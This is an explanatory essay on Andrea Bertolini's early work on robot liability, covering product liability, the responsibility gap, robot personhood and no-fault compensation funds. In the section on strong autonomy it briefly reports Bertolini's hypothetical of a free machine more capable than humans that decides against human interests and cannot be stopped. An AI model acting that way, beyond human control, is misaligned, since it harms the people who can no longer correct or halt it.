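# Andrea Bertolini's early case for moving robot liability from fault to risk management

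## Bertolini's early writings and the liability rules he started from

Andrea Bertolini is an Italian scholar of private law, the body of law that settles claims between people and firms. He works at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, and since 2013 he has written about who should pay when a robot injures someone or damages property. His early works on the subject run to 2016, and he wrote several of them with a senior colleague, Erica Palmerini. Much of the debate at the time was about whether a sophisticated robot is an agent that could answer for its own acts and, if not, which human was at fault. Bertolini thought both questions were poor guides and that lawmakers should instead choose, for each class of device, the rule that makes the device safe, compensates victims and lets useful technology reach the market. This risk-management approach often places liability on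 the party best able to reduce a risk and handle its cost, whether or not that party was careless.

In *Robots as Products* (2013), Bertolini called the search for a definition of "robot" pointless, because the word comes from fiction and people apply it to things as different as a vacuum cleaner, a prosthetic hand, a driverless car and a program with no body. He preferred to sort robots by physical form, degree of autonomy, function, surroundings and way of interacting with people, and to consider the legal problems of each kind separately.

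### The two authors and the RoboLaw project

In 2014 Bertolini was a post-doctoral researcher at Sant'Anna, where Palmerini was associate professor of private law. Bertolini had a doctorate from Sant'Anna and a master's degree from Yale. These details come from the author notes in Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014), *Upcoming Issues of EU Law*, a collection of studies for the European Parliament. Bertolini's later profile on Robohub, a robotics website, describes his research as comparative and based heavily on law and economics, the study of legal rules through the costs and incentives they create.

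Palmerini also coordinated RoboLaw, a research project on the law and ethics of new robotic technologies, and Bertolini was on its team. The project began on 1 March 2012 with €1,497,966 from the European Union, according to RoboLaw's *Project Description*. It ended in June 2014, according to *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe*, a record from Tilburg University, one of the project's partners. The researchers set out to learn whether existing law was adequate for robots, and compared European legal systems with those of the United States, Japan and China. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a set of guidelines for European policy makers as the most important planned outcome. Palmerini and Bertolini presented the results in Brussels in September 2014, according to Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's announcement, *Presentate le prime linee guida del "diritto robotico"*.

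CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* sets out a dilemma the project team saw in liability. Heavy liability may make robots safer and help the public to accept them, but it may also frighten firms and users and slow new products. Light liability could encourage experiments, but the people those experiments hurt may be worse off for it. In his writings of these years, Bertolini tries to avoid that trade-off, or at least to soften it.

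### The writings in order

- "Robots as Products" (2013), an article in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*, classes robots as objects, makes product liability the natural frame for the harm they cause, and allows departures from it for reasons of policy. It also separates "strong" autonomy (free will) from the "weak" kind (working unsupervised).
- "Robots and Liability – Justifying a Change in Perspective" (2014) fills pages 143 to 166 of a RoboLaw volume, *Rethinking Responsibility in Science and Technology*. Bertolini had given a talk with the same title in October 2013; EUCog's *Robots & Liability*, a conference page, summarises it as a comparison of the liability rules for persons with those for objects. Palmerini and Bertolini later cited the chapter, in Schulze and Staudenmayer's *Digital Revolution* (2016), for its discussion of whether robots challenge liability rules, of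 programming techniques, and of a lift that learns.
- "Regulating Robotics: A Challenge for Europe" (September 2014), with Palmerini, asks the European Parliament's legal affairs committee to judge rules for robots by their practical effects. The liability chapter is Bertolini's alone, and it deals in turn with driverless vehicles, prostheses, surgical robots and personal care robots.
- In the RoboLaw guidelines (2014), Bertolini wrote the legal analysis of robotic prostheses and, with Federico Azzarri, a part on computer-integrated surgical systems.
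- "Robotic Prostheses as Products Enhancing the Rights of People with Disabilities" (2015) draws on the UN disability convention, which commits states to promoting assistive technology, to argue for product liability rules kinder to both makers and victims.
- Two papers of 2016 take up insurance. Bertolini was one of the nine authors of *On Robots and Insurance* (Morachioli, Trieste and colleagues, 2016), and he wrote "Insurance and Risk Management for Robotic Devices" alone.
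- "Liability and Risk Management in Robotics" (2016), with Palmerini, is their chapter in the volume that Schulze and Staudenmayer edited. It gathers the earlier arguments and proposes moving from the attribution of liability to the management of risk. Those parts of the chapter are again Bertolini's.

### One accident under four sets of rules

A family owns a robot vacuum cleaner. The manual recommends keeping the room's door shut while the robot runs, but someone leaves it open. The robot rolls into the hallway, where a visitor trips over it and breaks her wrist.

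The robot cannot pay because it owns nothing and, according to CORDIS, had no legal personality in any of the countries that the RoboLaw researchers studied. Either a person or a firm pays, or the visitor bears the loss herself.

Fault liability, or negligence, is the traditional default in accident law. The visitor must show that somebody failed to take the care the law required. Here she has a good case against the family, who ignored the manual. Bertolini used almost the same example, with a neighbour as the victim, and thought an ordinary negligence standard could deal with it because the robot was a tool that its owner had let stray. But if the family had shut the door and a sound-looking latch had given way, nobody would have been careless, and the visitor would get nothing under this rule.

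Under strict liability she would not need to prove carelessness, only that her injury was connected to the defendant's conduct or to a defect in a thing for which the defendant is responsible. European codes already hold some owners strictly liable. Article 2052 of the Italian Civil Code, for instance, makes the owner of an animal liable for the harm it does. Bertolini was less sure than lawyers usually are that strict liability is better for victims. In a note to the 2016 chapter, he suggested that the heaviest burden may be proving what caused the harm, which the victim has to do under either rule. That burden could be large with robots, because a machine's behaviour may depend on its hardware, software, sensors and surroundings.

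If the vacuum cleaner belongs to a cleaning company whose employee left the door open, the company pays under vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for the acts of another. Bertolini argued that the company should pay because it profits from the employee's work and should bear the costs that work imposes on outsiders. Lawyers sometimes say instead that the employer chose its staff badly, but he treated this as largely a fiction, since an employer who proves it took every proper step still pays for harm that employees cause in the course of their work. Some legal systems make parents answer for their children in a similar way. If the family's young son had opened the door, his father might have to pay even if he was away. Italy's highest civil court decided in 1976 that a parent's absence on holiday did not remove this liability. Bertolini used these examples to show that the law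 holds people liable for events they could not directly control, though they do not make the robot an employee or a child.

The visitor might also seek compensation from the company that made the robot. For a long time contract law made this difficult, since she had bought nothing from the maker and even the family had probably dealt only with a shop. Product liability does not require the victim to have a contract with the producer. In the European Union it is based on the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which a 2024 directive is now replacing. Article 1 of the 1985 directive makes the producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. Under Article 4 the visitor must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. If she cannot identify the producer, Article 3 lets her treat the shop as the producer unless the shop names the producer or its own supplier within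 a reasonable time.

The term "defect" is difficult to apply. Under Article 6, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect, given its presentation, its foreseeable uses and the date it went on the market. A vacuum cleaner that drives at full speed into a person's ankle probably falls short of that standard, but one that leaves a room through an open door arguably does not. American law distinguishes three kinds of defect, and the distinction is useful even where it has no formal role. The visitor's robot might have had a badly fitted sensor (a manufacturing defect), the whole model might lack a sensor it should have (a design defect), or the manual might have lacked a warning about the door (a warning defect).

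Even if the visitor proves a defect, the producer has defences. Two of them matter for robots:

- Article 7(d) protects a producer whose product is defective because of a mandatory public rule. Suppose regulations required household robots to run almost silently, and the visitor tripped because she did not hear this one coming. The producer could rely on the defence. It could not do so merely because the robot met every technical standard and then failed to notice her foot.
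- Article 7(e) contains the development risk defence. The producer escapes if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. A sensor that fails near a common floor polish, through a chemical reaction unknown to science, might qualify. A failure that ordinary testing would have exposed would not.

Article 16 lets each member state cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap can't be lower than 70 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro. Liability might reach that figure if a defect injured many people, as a software fault in every car of a popular model could.

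Bertolini thought courts applied strict product liability less strictly than its name suggests. To judge a design, they ask what the producer could have foreseen and whether a safer alternative was reasonable, which is close to asking whether the producer took enough care. The effect is clearest in the United States, but he also found it to some extent in Europe.

### Liability as a cost that the law can move

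The visitor's injury costs, say, €20,000 in treatment and lost earnings. After the accident, a rule can only leave that cost with her or pass it to somebody else, so Bertolini described liability in private law as "the shifting of a cost from one side to another". To decide who should bear it, he turned to law and economics, citing among others Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's 1972 article on property and liability rules and Steven Shavell's work on accidents. The grounds he took from them are a party's ability to prevent the harm, insure against it, and keep down the cost of making arrangements and settling claims.

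Prevention is the easiest to put into figures. Suppose one robot in 10,000 causes an accident like this during its working life, and a sensor costing €1 would prevent all such accidents. The expected harm is €20,000 divided by 10,000, or €2 per robot. A producer that must pay for the harm will fit the sensor, because €1 is less than €2, while one that never pays has little reason to unless customers ask for it. Cost internalisation means making those who create a risk bear the cost of the harm it causes, and it is the main economic argument for liability of any kind.

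American courts often use a similar sum to judge a product's design. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who devised it, leaving out a precaution is unreasonable when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. In the example B is €1 and P × L is €2, so the missing sensor would count against the producer.

Now let the sensor cost €3. A negligence rule does not require it, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. A strictly liable producer will not fit it either, because paying €2 in damages is cheaper than spending €3 to avoid them. Strict liability shifts the €2 loss from the victims to the producer but leaves the robot as dangerous as before. Bertolini made this point by citing the American judge and scholar Richard Posner, who argued that liability without negligence adds no incentive to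 improve safety and only raises the product's price to cover more insurance. This conclusion is a little too strong. A higher price also makes buyers pay for the risk their machines impose on others, and some will buy a safer model or none. The calculation also depends on a court being able to work out B, P and L with reasonable accuracy, which seems optimistic for a new kind of robot. If courts tend to miss precautions that the producer knows about, strict liability does improve safety.

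Insurance gives a different reason to hold the producer liable. A producer that sells 100,000 robots can expect about ten of these accidents, costing €200,000 in all, and it can buy cover and add roughly €2 to the price of each robot. The visitor cannot plan for her accident this way. Bertolini thought this ability to predict and spread costs could justify strict product liability better than the producer's control over the design does. He added that the producer may pass the cost on to buyers, to an extent that depends on how far sales fall when the price rises.

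The idea behind these calculations comes from a parable that Calabresi devised for his classes and Bertolini retold in the 2016 chapter. An evil deity offers mankind a gift that would make life better and more enjoyable, in return for a number of innocent victims every year. Calabresi had the car in mind. Bertolini applied the story to robots and concluded that deciding which gifts to accept, and at what sacrifice, is a matter of public policy. He noted that the harm may fall on people who never use the technology. The visitor is one of them. She did not buy the robot and had no say in the bargain. She could fairly complain about that, but a policy that counts only the total number of accidents would not take it into account.

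The grounds for choosing who pays can also point to different people. In the hallway accident, the family could have prevented the harm most easily, by shutting a door. The producer is probably better placed to insure against it. A claim against the family would be the simplest to settle, because it would require evidence about a door rather than an engineer's report on a navigation system. Bertolini did not rank these considerations in the 2013 article. He left lawmakers to weigh them for each kind of device, along with the size of its market and its value to society. He thought the law could treat the robot vacuum cleaner like any other household appliance, without a special rule.

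## Why a robot's autonomy does not decide who pays

Bertolini also did not think that a far more sophisticated robot needs a special rule merely because of how it works. In the 2013 article, Bertolini went through the features that other writers believed made robots legally different and asked whether each should change who pays for an accident.

Being a robot could not be enough to decide who pays, because the word "robot" has no clear boundary. Bertolini quoted a dictionary entry that includes South African traffic lights. Defining a robot as a machine that does a task by itself doesn't help. A cash dispenser does that too, as he pointed out in Heusel and colleagues, and some robots work only under direct human control. That left two narrower features, autonomy and the ability to learn.

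### Strong and weak autonomy

Bertolini complained that lawyers used "autonomy" loosely, often to mean unpredictability. The two are different, since a robot that works alone may follow a completely predictable program, and a machine can behave unexpectedly even under constant human control. He therefore split the term into a strong and a weak sense.

A being with strong autonomy sets its own goals and acts on them freely, which for Bertolini requires self-awareness as well as free will. Such a machine would be a legal subject rather than an object. It could own property and use it to pay damages, and it would fear punishment, so he thought existing liability rules could apply to it much as they do to people. Legislators would have to decide whether to give it equal rights, and he warned that anything less might be discriminatory.

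No robot came close to having free will in 2013. Bertolini suggested a test for it, adapted from Alan Turing's, in which a robot would have to show intention by giving rational explanations for its actions. The test is less convincing now, because a language model can give a fluent reason for almost anything it does, and few people would take that alone as proof of free will.

Bertolini also argued that nobody should build such a machine. He took one argument from Mathias Gutman and two colleagues, who held that a machine made for a purpose can never give up that status by its own decision. Even if its maker wanted it to be an end in itself, that would be the maker's choice, so the machine would not be free. This argument seems too broad, because it would also imply that children are not free, since they do not choose to exist either. Bertolini's own argument was that a free machine with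 greater abilities than ours might decide against human interests, and people could not stop it. If its makers programmed it never to harm anyone, it would be a tool again, and the law could treat it as one. The danger he described is a reason for caution, but it has little to do with consciousness, because an unconscious machine could be just as hard to stop.

Weak autonomy is the ability to work unsupervised in a complex environment. Driverless cars, drones and vacuum cleaners all have it to some degree. A human has set the machine's goal, though the machine may find its own way there, even by steps inside a neural network that nobody can trace. Bertolini compared this with the law of agency, under which one person (the agent) makes contracts for another (the principal). An agent told to buy a house may choose the house and negotiate the price, and the contract still binds the principal.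 He reasoned that if the law can attribute an adult's free choices to somebody else, it can also attribute a machine's choices to somebody else.

Bertolini did not mean that a robot could legally be an agent. The comparison is imperfect because a principal wants the agent to make a contract, whereas nobody wants an accident. It also does not settle who should pay, the user who chose the goal or the producer who built the machine that pursued it.

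### The comparison with animals

In 2009, Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed treating robots like animals, so that the owner would pay for the harm they cause. They saw this as a realistic rule until robots could pass the Turing test. Bertolini replied that keepers are liable because animals are unpredictable by nature. A dog that chases a cat and trips its owner is following an instinct against its training. A robot has no instincts, and even if it causes harm by misjudging its surroundings or making a choice its program allows, it is doing the job somebody built it for.

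But Bertolini had also given another reason for holding an animal's keeper liable. An animal owns nothing, and the keeper, who enjoys having it, should bear the costs of that choice. This applies equally to someone who buys a robot. The difference in behaviour may be a reason to sue the producer, but it doesn't excuse the owner. Bertolini largely accepted this. He thought an owner could be liable for misusing a robot, or even without fault if the owner was in the best position to prevent the harm or compensate for it, but not because the robot was autonomous.

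He was still making the point eight years later. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission had linked the risk of severe harm partly to whether a technology moves autonomously and operates in public spaces. In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he and Francesca Episcopo, another private lawyer in Pisa, objected that a smart-home system can burn down a private house without moving. Software that trades shares or diagnoses illness can also do severe harm. If the law treated movement as the danger, it might push factories towards fixed robots even where mobile ones were more useful.

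### Matthias's responsibility gap

Machines that learn are the harder case. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some of them do. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control, and for most purposes he treated moral and legal responsibility together. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual. The user is responsible if a candle burns down the house in normal use, but the maker is responsible if it explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that. This division of responsibility breaks down when a machine changes its own rules while in use.

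Matthias imagined a Mars rover that stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, then uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly coded, and that the rover relied on facts it had gathered on Mars, which were not in the original program.

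Matthias's other well-known example is a lift system in an office tower that learns by trial and error how people move around the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that the system will approach the shortest overall waiting time, but it cannot prove what the system will do on a particular afternoon. Matthias saw such mistakes as part of learning by trial and error, not as bad engineering. The lifts have to adapt when a conference fills one floor for a week and adapt again when it ends, and the producer cannot remove the errors this involves without also removing the system's ability to learn. Matthias thought people would not give up machines this useful, so morality and law would have to find a way to deal with the gap.

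Bertolini answered that the loss of control was "more apparent than real", because most learning takes place before sale. He argued that a producer should not release a robot until it is at least as safe as the alternatives already in use, just as a guide dog finishes its training before it is given to a blind person. In evolutionary robotics, a computer breeds successive generations of control programs and keeps the best, but that program stops changing before it is sold. He also doubted that the rover was really learning, since it was doing exactly what its makers had built it to do, and they would have programmed it with everything known about terrain and tested it at length.

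The lift does go on learning after sale, so he needed a different answer. A producer can foresee that traffic in a large building will vary. It should design the system to recognise an unusual week and not rely on it too heavily, and to let users override the program and call a lift urgently. A producer that leaves out these safeguards should pay. More generally, a producer chooses whether to let a machine modify itself after sale, and should do so only when it can keep the machine within safe limits.

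These demands are sensible, but the lift example makes them look easier to meet than they are. A passenger who has waited ten minutes has time to press an override button. Matthias also described a robot pet, an advanced version of Sony's AIBO, that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child before anyone could use an override. The producer could have set a speed limit, and Bertolini would presumably say that it should have. But a limit works only against dangers the producer has thought of, and Matthias was worried about the others. The lift example also fits poorly with the 1985 directive, which covers personal injury and damage to private property, so the executive probably could not use it to recover his lost business.

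Bertolini also rejected the principle that liability requires control. He pointed out that employers and parents are liable even though they have only what he called indirect control, such as training and properly equipping staff or bringing a child up well. A producer that designs and tests a robot has at least as much influence over what it does, and an adult employee is far more autonomous than any robot he could foresee. Even without that influence, the producer might be the right party to pay because it can insure.

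This seems right as an argument about money, and Matthias had allowed for it in a footnote that named taxation and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. But it does not settle the question of blame. In 2021, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps and identified Matthias's as the "culpability gap", the risk that no human can legitimately be blamed for what happened. The comparison with employers does not close that gap, because an employer who pays for an employee's accident may have done nothing wrong. Bertolini accepted that compensation and moral judgement can be separated, which is probably acceptable to a private lawyer but may not be to the child's parents.

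Bertolini later weakened this argument. In *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022), he and Episcopo called the responsibility gap "only apparent", arguing that product liability rests on the producer's full control of the product. In 2013 he had denied that control fully explains product liability. His earlier position is safer, because if liability depended on full control, Matthias could establish a responsibility gap with just one machine that its producer does not fully control.

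### Unpredictable and unforeseeable

Matthias thought it unjust to hold a producer responsible for the lift's behaviour if the producer could not predict it. Bertolini replied that product liability depends on whether a risk was foreseeable, not on whether the machine's behaviour was predictable. A machine's action is unpredictable if nobody can say beforehand that it will happen at a given moment. A risk is legally unforeseeable only if nobody could have recognised it with existing knowledge, or if it comes from a wholly remote use of the product. He called risks that nobody could recognise "unknown unknowns" and treated all others as foreseeable, except those from remote uses. For example, an engineer can foresee that pedestrians will step in front of driverless cars, even though nobody can predict when a particular pedestrian will do so.

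The distinction also helps answer a comment by Anders Sandberg that EUCog reproduced on its page about Bertolini's October 2013 talk. Sandberg wrote that complex behaviour can be intrinsically unpredictable, even to the agent that determined it. Even if that is true, a producer that knows roughly how often something goes wrong can still take precautions and buy insurance.

Whether an accident was foreseeable depends on how broadly the risk is described. A producer can easily foresee that a robot pet may bump into a child, but it is much harder to foresee that the pet may teach itself to gallop to save its battery and hit a child at speed. Almost any accident is foreseeable under a broad enough description, and Bertolini's definition favours broad ones. To that extent, he eliminates the gap only by definition. Courts have good reason to think in terms of kinds of harm, since no producer foresees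 an accident in every detail. But the fact that a kind of harm was foreseeable does not show that the producer could have prevented the accident.

Bertolini added that even when a risk is foreseeable, the victim must prove that a safer design was possible. If the robot pet was as safe as anyone could make a pet that learns, the child's family may lose. Elsewhere in the article, he wrote that if no safety device is possible and the producer includes the dangerous capacity anyway, the producer should compensate the victim. The two statements agree only if leaving out the capacity counts as a safer design. A court could then treat the learning itself as the defect, which would help victims but might keep many learning machines off the market.

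In 2013, Bertolini valued the development risk defence as part of the law's flexibility, but it can leave a victim without compensation. Suppose a court decides that the defect was the pet's tendency to gallop, and that nobody could have discovered it before sale. The producer pays nothing. If nobody was careless, a negligence claim fails as well, so the responsibility gap remains and the child bears the loss. If the court instead describes the defect as a general tendency of learning robots to find dangerous shortcuts, the defence probably fails, because engineers know about that tendency.

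Bertolini soon became less comfortable with this. In his 2014 chapter for Heusel and colleagues, he warned that care robots might meet so many situations that some effects would be unforeseeable, and that the development risk defence could then shield their producers. He also expected victims to have trouble proving a malfunction, so he suggested fitting these robots with black boxes to record their sensor data and decisions. By 2021 he thought records would not be enough, because a victim would have to pay an engineer to interpret them. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that claimants may need to be excused from proving the defect and the causal link, which would be presumed unless the producer or operator successfully contested them. In 2022, Bertolini and Episcopo listed the defence's "undesired implications" among the directive's weaknesses.

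His confidence in foresight also depended on two assumptions about the technology of 2013: that a robot's tasks, however numerous, can be listed, and that its training can finish before sale. General-purpose AI models weaken the first assumption. Developers train these models on broad data instead of for one job, and the owner of a robot that runs on one in 2026 may ask in ordinary words for a task that the manufacturer never listed. Testing can then cover only a sample of what the robot might have to do. A request to clear the table could involve a lit candle or somebody's medicine. The assumption about training is more plausible, since a developer can fix the model before release, but even a fixed model may respond differently to each new room and instruction, and an update can replace it overnight. Bertolini had considered a robot cook that downloads recipes, and thought either the programmer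 or the hardware producer could be liable for bad software. He treated the split between them as a detail for their contract, but it matters more if one company's model controls many other companies' robots. He is still right that somebody chose to sell the capacity, but it is harder to believe that the seller could have listed the dangers.

### Personhood as a legal tool

The law treats a company as a legal person, although nobody thinks a company has a mind. Bertolini accepted in 2013 that the law could treat a robot the same way, provided that somebody named a specific purpose and considered whether other tools would serve that purpose equally well. His example was a software agent that makes contracts. A public register could show the limits of the agent's authority, the largest debt it may take on and whom it represents.

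Bertolini saw less use for robot personhood in dealing with accidents. A robot with no income can pay only from money that a person or firm has put in, so a human still bears the cost, and personhood mainly limits how much they pay. If the robot holds €50,000 and causes an injury worth €200,000, the victim is left €150,000 short. Compulsory insurance or a statutory cap could do much the same without creating a new kind of person. If the robot earned fees, its users would in effect be paying a tax to cover accidents, which a no-fault scheme could also collect. Because a robot cannot meaningfully be called careless, it would presumably be liable for all the harm it caused, and whoever financed it could lose the protection that a producer has under a negligence rule.

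A year later he was more willing to try it. In Heusel and colleagues (2014), he proposed a care robot with its own capital, which it could use to meet its obligations and pay damages. The robot would charge for its services, with part of the fee going to the owner as a dividend and the rest available to cover future accidents. People could hold shares in the robot, and it could make transactions that someone had expressly authorised, such as a sale. The idea had some practical basis, because a European project called Robot-ERA was developing an outdoor robot to go to a shop, buy something and bring it back. Bertolini conceded that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

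The proposal has a weakness that Bertolini did not address in the chapter. The person most likely to be hurt by a care robot is the elderly or disabled person it looks after. If she also pays the fees, she is paying into the fund that would compensate her for her own injury, while the arrangement shields the people behind the robot. Bertolini did worry in the chapter about leaving the burden on vulnerable users who had to buy their own insurance, and the same worry applies to the fees.

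In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an "electronic personality" for robots, but in 2020 it declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the Commission's experts for excluding electronic personhood altogether. In the 2022 article, which gives the fuller argument, they separate an "ontological" case for personhood, which depends on what the machine is, from a "functional" one, which depends on what the legal status would achieve. They reject the ontological case for all current machines, and add that a sanction cannot deter something that does not fear it. But they think personhood could sometimes simplify legal relations, make a system traceable through registration, or keep its assets separate from its owner's. Such personhood would carry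 no moral status and would need a separate justification for each class of application.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had taken the opposite view in 2017. They accepted that the law could make machines legal persons but called doing so "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome", because victims would find it hard to hold an electronic person to account when it violated their rights. Bertolini and Episcopo replied that this may be true of some machines but does not justify denying personhood to all of them. They pointed out that contracts alone could describe everything a company does, yet nobody concludes that companies are useless.

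They are right that the objection does not rule out every case. But Bryson and her colleagues have the stronger argument about accidents. Bertolini himself said that in those cases personhood mostly limits what the victim can recover. His best example for personhood is a software agent trading on capital markets, but even there an ordinary company could own the software and a regulator could keep the register.

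## Separating safety from compensation

In 2013 Bertolini expected ordinary product liability to work for most robots, since courts could revise their view of what was foreseeable as engineers learned more. He already criticized product liability because American cases were expensive and could end in excessive awards, and because European courts had decided so few cases under the 1985 directive that some lawyers doubted it protected consumers. But these criticisms applied equally to other products, so he did not base a general reform on them.

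A year later, in his chapter for Heusel and colleagues, he gave them much more weight. He told the European Parliament that product liability had not substantially raised safety, that disputes over a product's design used up money that could have gone to victims, and that the uncertainty deterred some victims from suing. Product liability could also have a technology-chilling effect, the delay or loss of a useful product because its legal risk is too large or too uncertain. He kept part of his earlier view. In *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (2017), Leenes, Palmerini, Bertolini and colleagues still found existing legal frameworks often "relatively robust", though they warned that product liability might hold back fully autonomous cars.

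Galasso and Luo write in *Punishing Robots* that accident law aims both to deter people from injuring others and to compensate those who are injured. Bertolini proposed using a separate tool for each aim. For safety, independent technical bodies, chiefly the European standards organisations, would write requirements for one narrow class of device, such as artificial arms, and update them often. Nobody could sell a device that failed to meet them. The European directives of the time were far too broad for this. One set of rules covered both exoskeletons and surgical gloves, and another covered almost any machine with a moving part. In 2013 he had cited a better model, an American lawnmower rule that limited how many seconds the blade could take to stop, which an engineer can test with a stopwatch.

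### Exemptions, caps and no-fault schemes

If standards ensure safety, lawmakers can choose how to compensate victims with less concern for how that choice affects robot design. Bertolini considered three methods of compensation.

A liability exemption stops the victim from suing the producer. The producer then knows its legal costs while it is still designing the device, because it only has to meet the standard. Bertolini thought competition would also keep producers careful, since customers leave a firm whose products fail. But an exemption leaves the victim uncompensated, as he acknowledged, and reputation is weak protection for a pedestrian who was never a customer. Article 16 of the 1985 directive only allows member states to set a high cap on liability, so a full exemption would have required new European legislation, although Bertolini wrote that the article already contemplated exemptions.

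A liability cap preserves the right to sue but limits what the producer pays. With a cap of €200,000, a victim who loses €455,000 must still prove the defect, and even if she does, €255,000 of her loss goes uncompensated. A cap of €2 million would cover her loss but would do little to reassure a small producer.

Under a no-fault scheme, the victim applies to a fund and shows that it covers her kind of accident, without having to prove carelessness or a defect. New Zealand has the most comprehensive scheme, and Bertolini also pointed to examples in Sweden and France. Payment is quicker and more certain than in court, but usually lower. The weakness he took most seriously was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. He hoped that fines, criminal law and the safety standards would limit it.

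### The prosthetic hand

His best case for a fund is a robotic hand that infers, imperfectly, the wearer's intended movement from muscle or nerve signals. According to a note in Bertolini's article *Robotic prostheses as products enhancing the rights of people with disabilities* (2015), software interprets a 900-millisecond signal much more accurately than a 300-millisecond one, but waiting that long for every grip is impractical. Experiments on monkeys had reached an average accuracy of about 85%.

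If a prosthetic hand opens when it should stay closed, the wearer may break some eggs while carrying shopping, drop a weight on herself in a gym, or kill someone while driving. The fault is the same each time, but the producer cannot predict the damages it will owe because the wearer takes the hand everywhere. Proving the fault is also difficult. Bertolini mentioned an Austrian man with two prosthetic arms who died in a car crash. He used the case to show what a court would have to work out, without suggesting that the arms caused the crash.

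As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people wear the same model of prosthetic hand, and it causes ten accidents in an average year. Nine cost €5,000 each and one costs €455,000, for a total of €500,000, or €500 per wearer. The actual total can vary widely from year to year. If serious accidents happen independently, at an average of one a year, the producer will have none in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%. With the nine small accidents unchanged, its bill would be €45,000 in a year with no serious accident and €955,000 in a year with two. A fund covering 100,000 wearers would expect about 100 serious accidents a year, and its total costs would rarely differ from the average by more than a fifth.

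Litigation makes compensation more expensive. If 40% of the money goes on lawyers, experts and courts, delivering €500 to victims costs €500 ÷ 0.6, or about €833 per wearer. A fund that spends 10% on overheads needs €500 ÷ 0.9, or about €556. The scheme's attraction is this saving of about €277, which depends on the fund paying for the same accidents. Bertolini's fund would also pay when the hand had no defect. If that doubled the number of claims, with the same mix of costs, the fund would need about €1,111 per wearer. More victims would receive money, which may be worth paying for, but the scheme would no longer be cheaper than the courts.

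The 2015 article specified some of the fund's limits. The fund would not cover harm unrelated to the artificial limb, and it might pay for pain and suffering only if the bodily injury was serious. If a wearer hurt somebody on purpose, the victim would have to sue the wearer, and the fund would pay only if the wearer could not and nobody could rule out a malfunction. A producer would lose its exemption if an initial review of the claim revealed gross negligence or knowing wrongdoing. Bertolini wanted producers to finance the fund through a tax or a percentage of the price, with help from the state, because the market was too small to attract private insurers.

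He justified this special treatment by citing Article 4(g) of the UN disability convention, which the European Union has ratified and which gives priority to affordable assistive technology. That provision is a good reason to help people obtain prostheses, but it does not mention liability, and a government could comply by funding research or buying the prosthetic hands itself. Wearers are also the people most likely to be hurt, so a fund that paid them much less than a court would be hard to reconcile with a convention meant to protect them.

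### Cars, surgeons and care robots

Driverless cars have a much larger market, so Bertolini started from existing motor insurance. The owner would buy third-party insurance, which covers harm to others, and the insurer would pay the victim. (By 2016 he had doubts about making insurance compulsory.) If the car had malfunctioned, the insurer could ordinarily sue the producer to recover the payment. Bertolini saw that this would barely reduce the chilling effect, since the producer would still be sued, only by the insurer instead of the victim. He therefore suggested exempting the producer whenever an independent body had certified that the car met the technical standards. Alternatively, victims could claim from their own insurer or from a fund by proving only that a driverless car was involved. He favoured the industry for safety reasons. He cited an estimate that human error causes 97% of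 road accidents, and feared that strict liability in the early years would delay cars that could prevent many of them.

Bertolini kept fault-based liability for surgical robots. He argued that a surgeon operating through a robot should answer for negligence, because that standard lets a judge consider everything that affected the operation. But a patient hurt by a surgeon's mistake might blame the machine instead, because the producer's stricter liability made that claim easier to win. Bertolini therefore proposed limiting the patient's right to sue the producer. The patient could sue the surgeon for malpractice and the hospital for a failure of the machine it had chosen to use, and the hospital could seek recourse from the producer. He raised the concern more generally in a later position paper, Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics*, where he argued that closer cooperation between people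 and machines can make several sets of liability rules apply at once, which leads to more litigation and makes new products harder to insure.

A hospital can probably judge a technical claim better than a patient can. But it may hesitate to sue a supplier it depends on, and Bertolini noted that only a few firms in the world made surgical robots. He did not settle whether the hospital would pay for a malfunction it could not have prevented. If it would not, an injured patient might have nobody to sue. The da Vinci surgical robot recorded every command it received, but patients and hospitals could not normally obtain the record. Bertolini wanted the law to give patients access on request. He also wanted a European certificate for surgeons, with simulator training and an exam, because at the time any doctor with access to a robot could use it without experience.

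Bertolini did not choose a single rule for care robots because they were too varied. He suggested black boxes and legal personhood, as well as no-fault schemes where users were too vulnerable to bear the cost of insurance. Long-term care insurance could help people buy or lease the robots.

### What a levy does to the producer's incentives

Bertolini's proposals remove the producer's most direct financial reason to prevent accidents. Posner, whom he had cited in 2013, doubted only that strict liability makes producers more careful than negligence liability does. It doesn't follow that producers would be just as careful without either.

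Bertolini replied that a levy would make producers internalise at least part of the cost. It does this for the industry as a whole, since the price of every hand then includes a share of the harm that hands cause, but it makes an individual producer internalise much less of the cost of its own accidents. Suppose ten firms of equal size make hands, and one could spend €100 per hand to prevent accidents costing €300 per wearer. If it pays for its own accidents, it gains €200 per hand by making the change. If all ten share the bill through a flat levy, the firm still spends €100 per hand but its levy falls by only €30. A levy set as a percentage of the price weakens the incentive slightly more, because the levy is higher on a safer hand that costs more.

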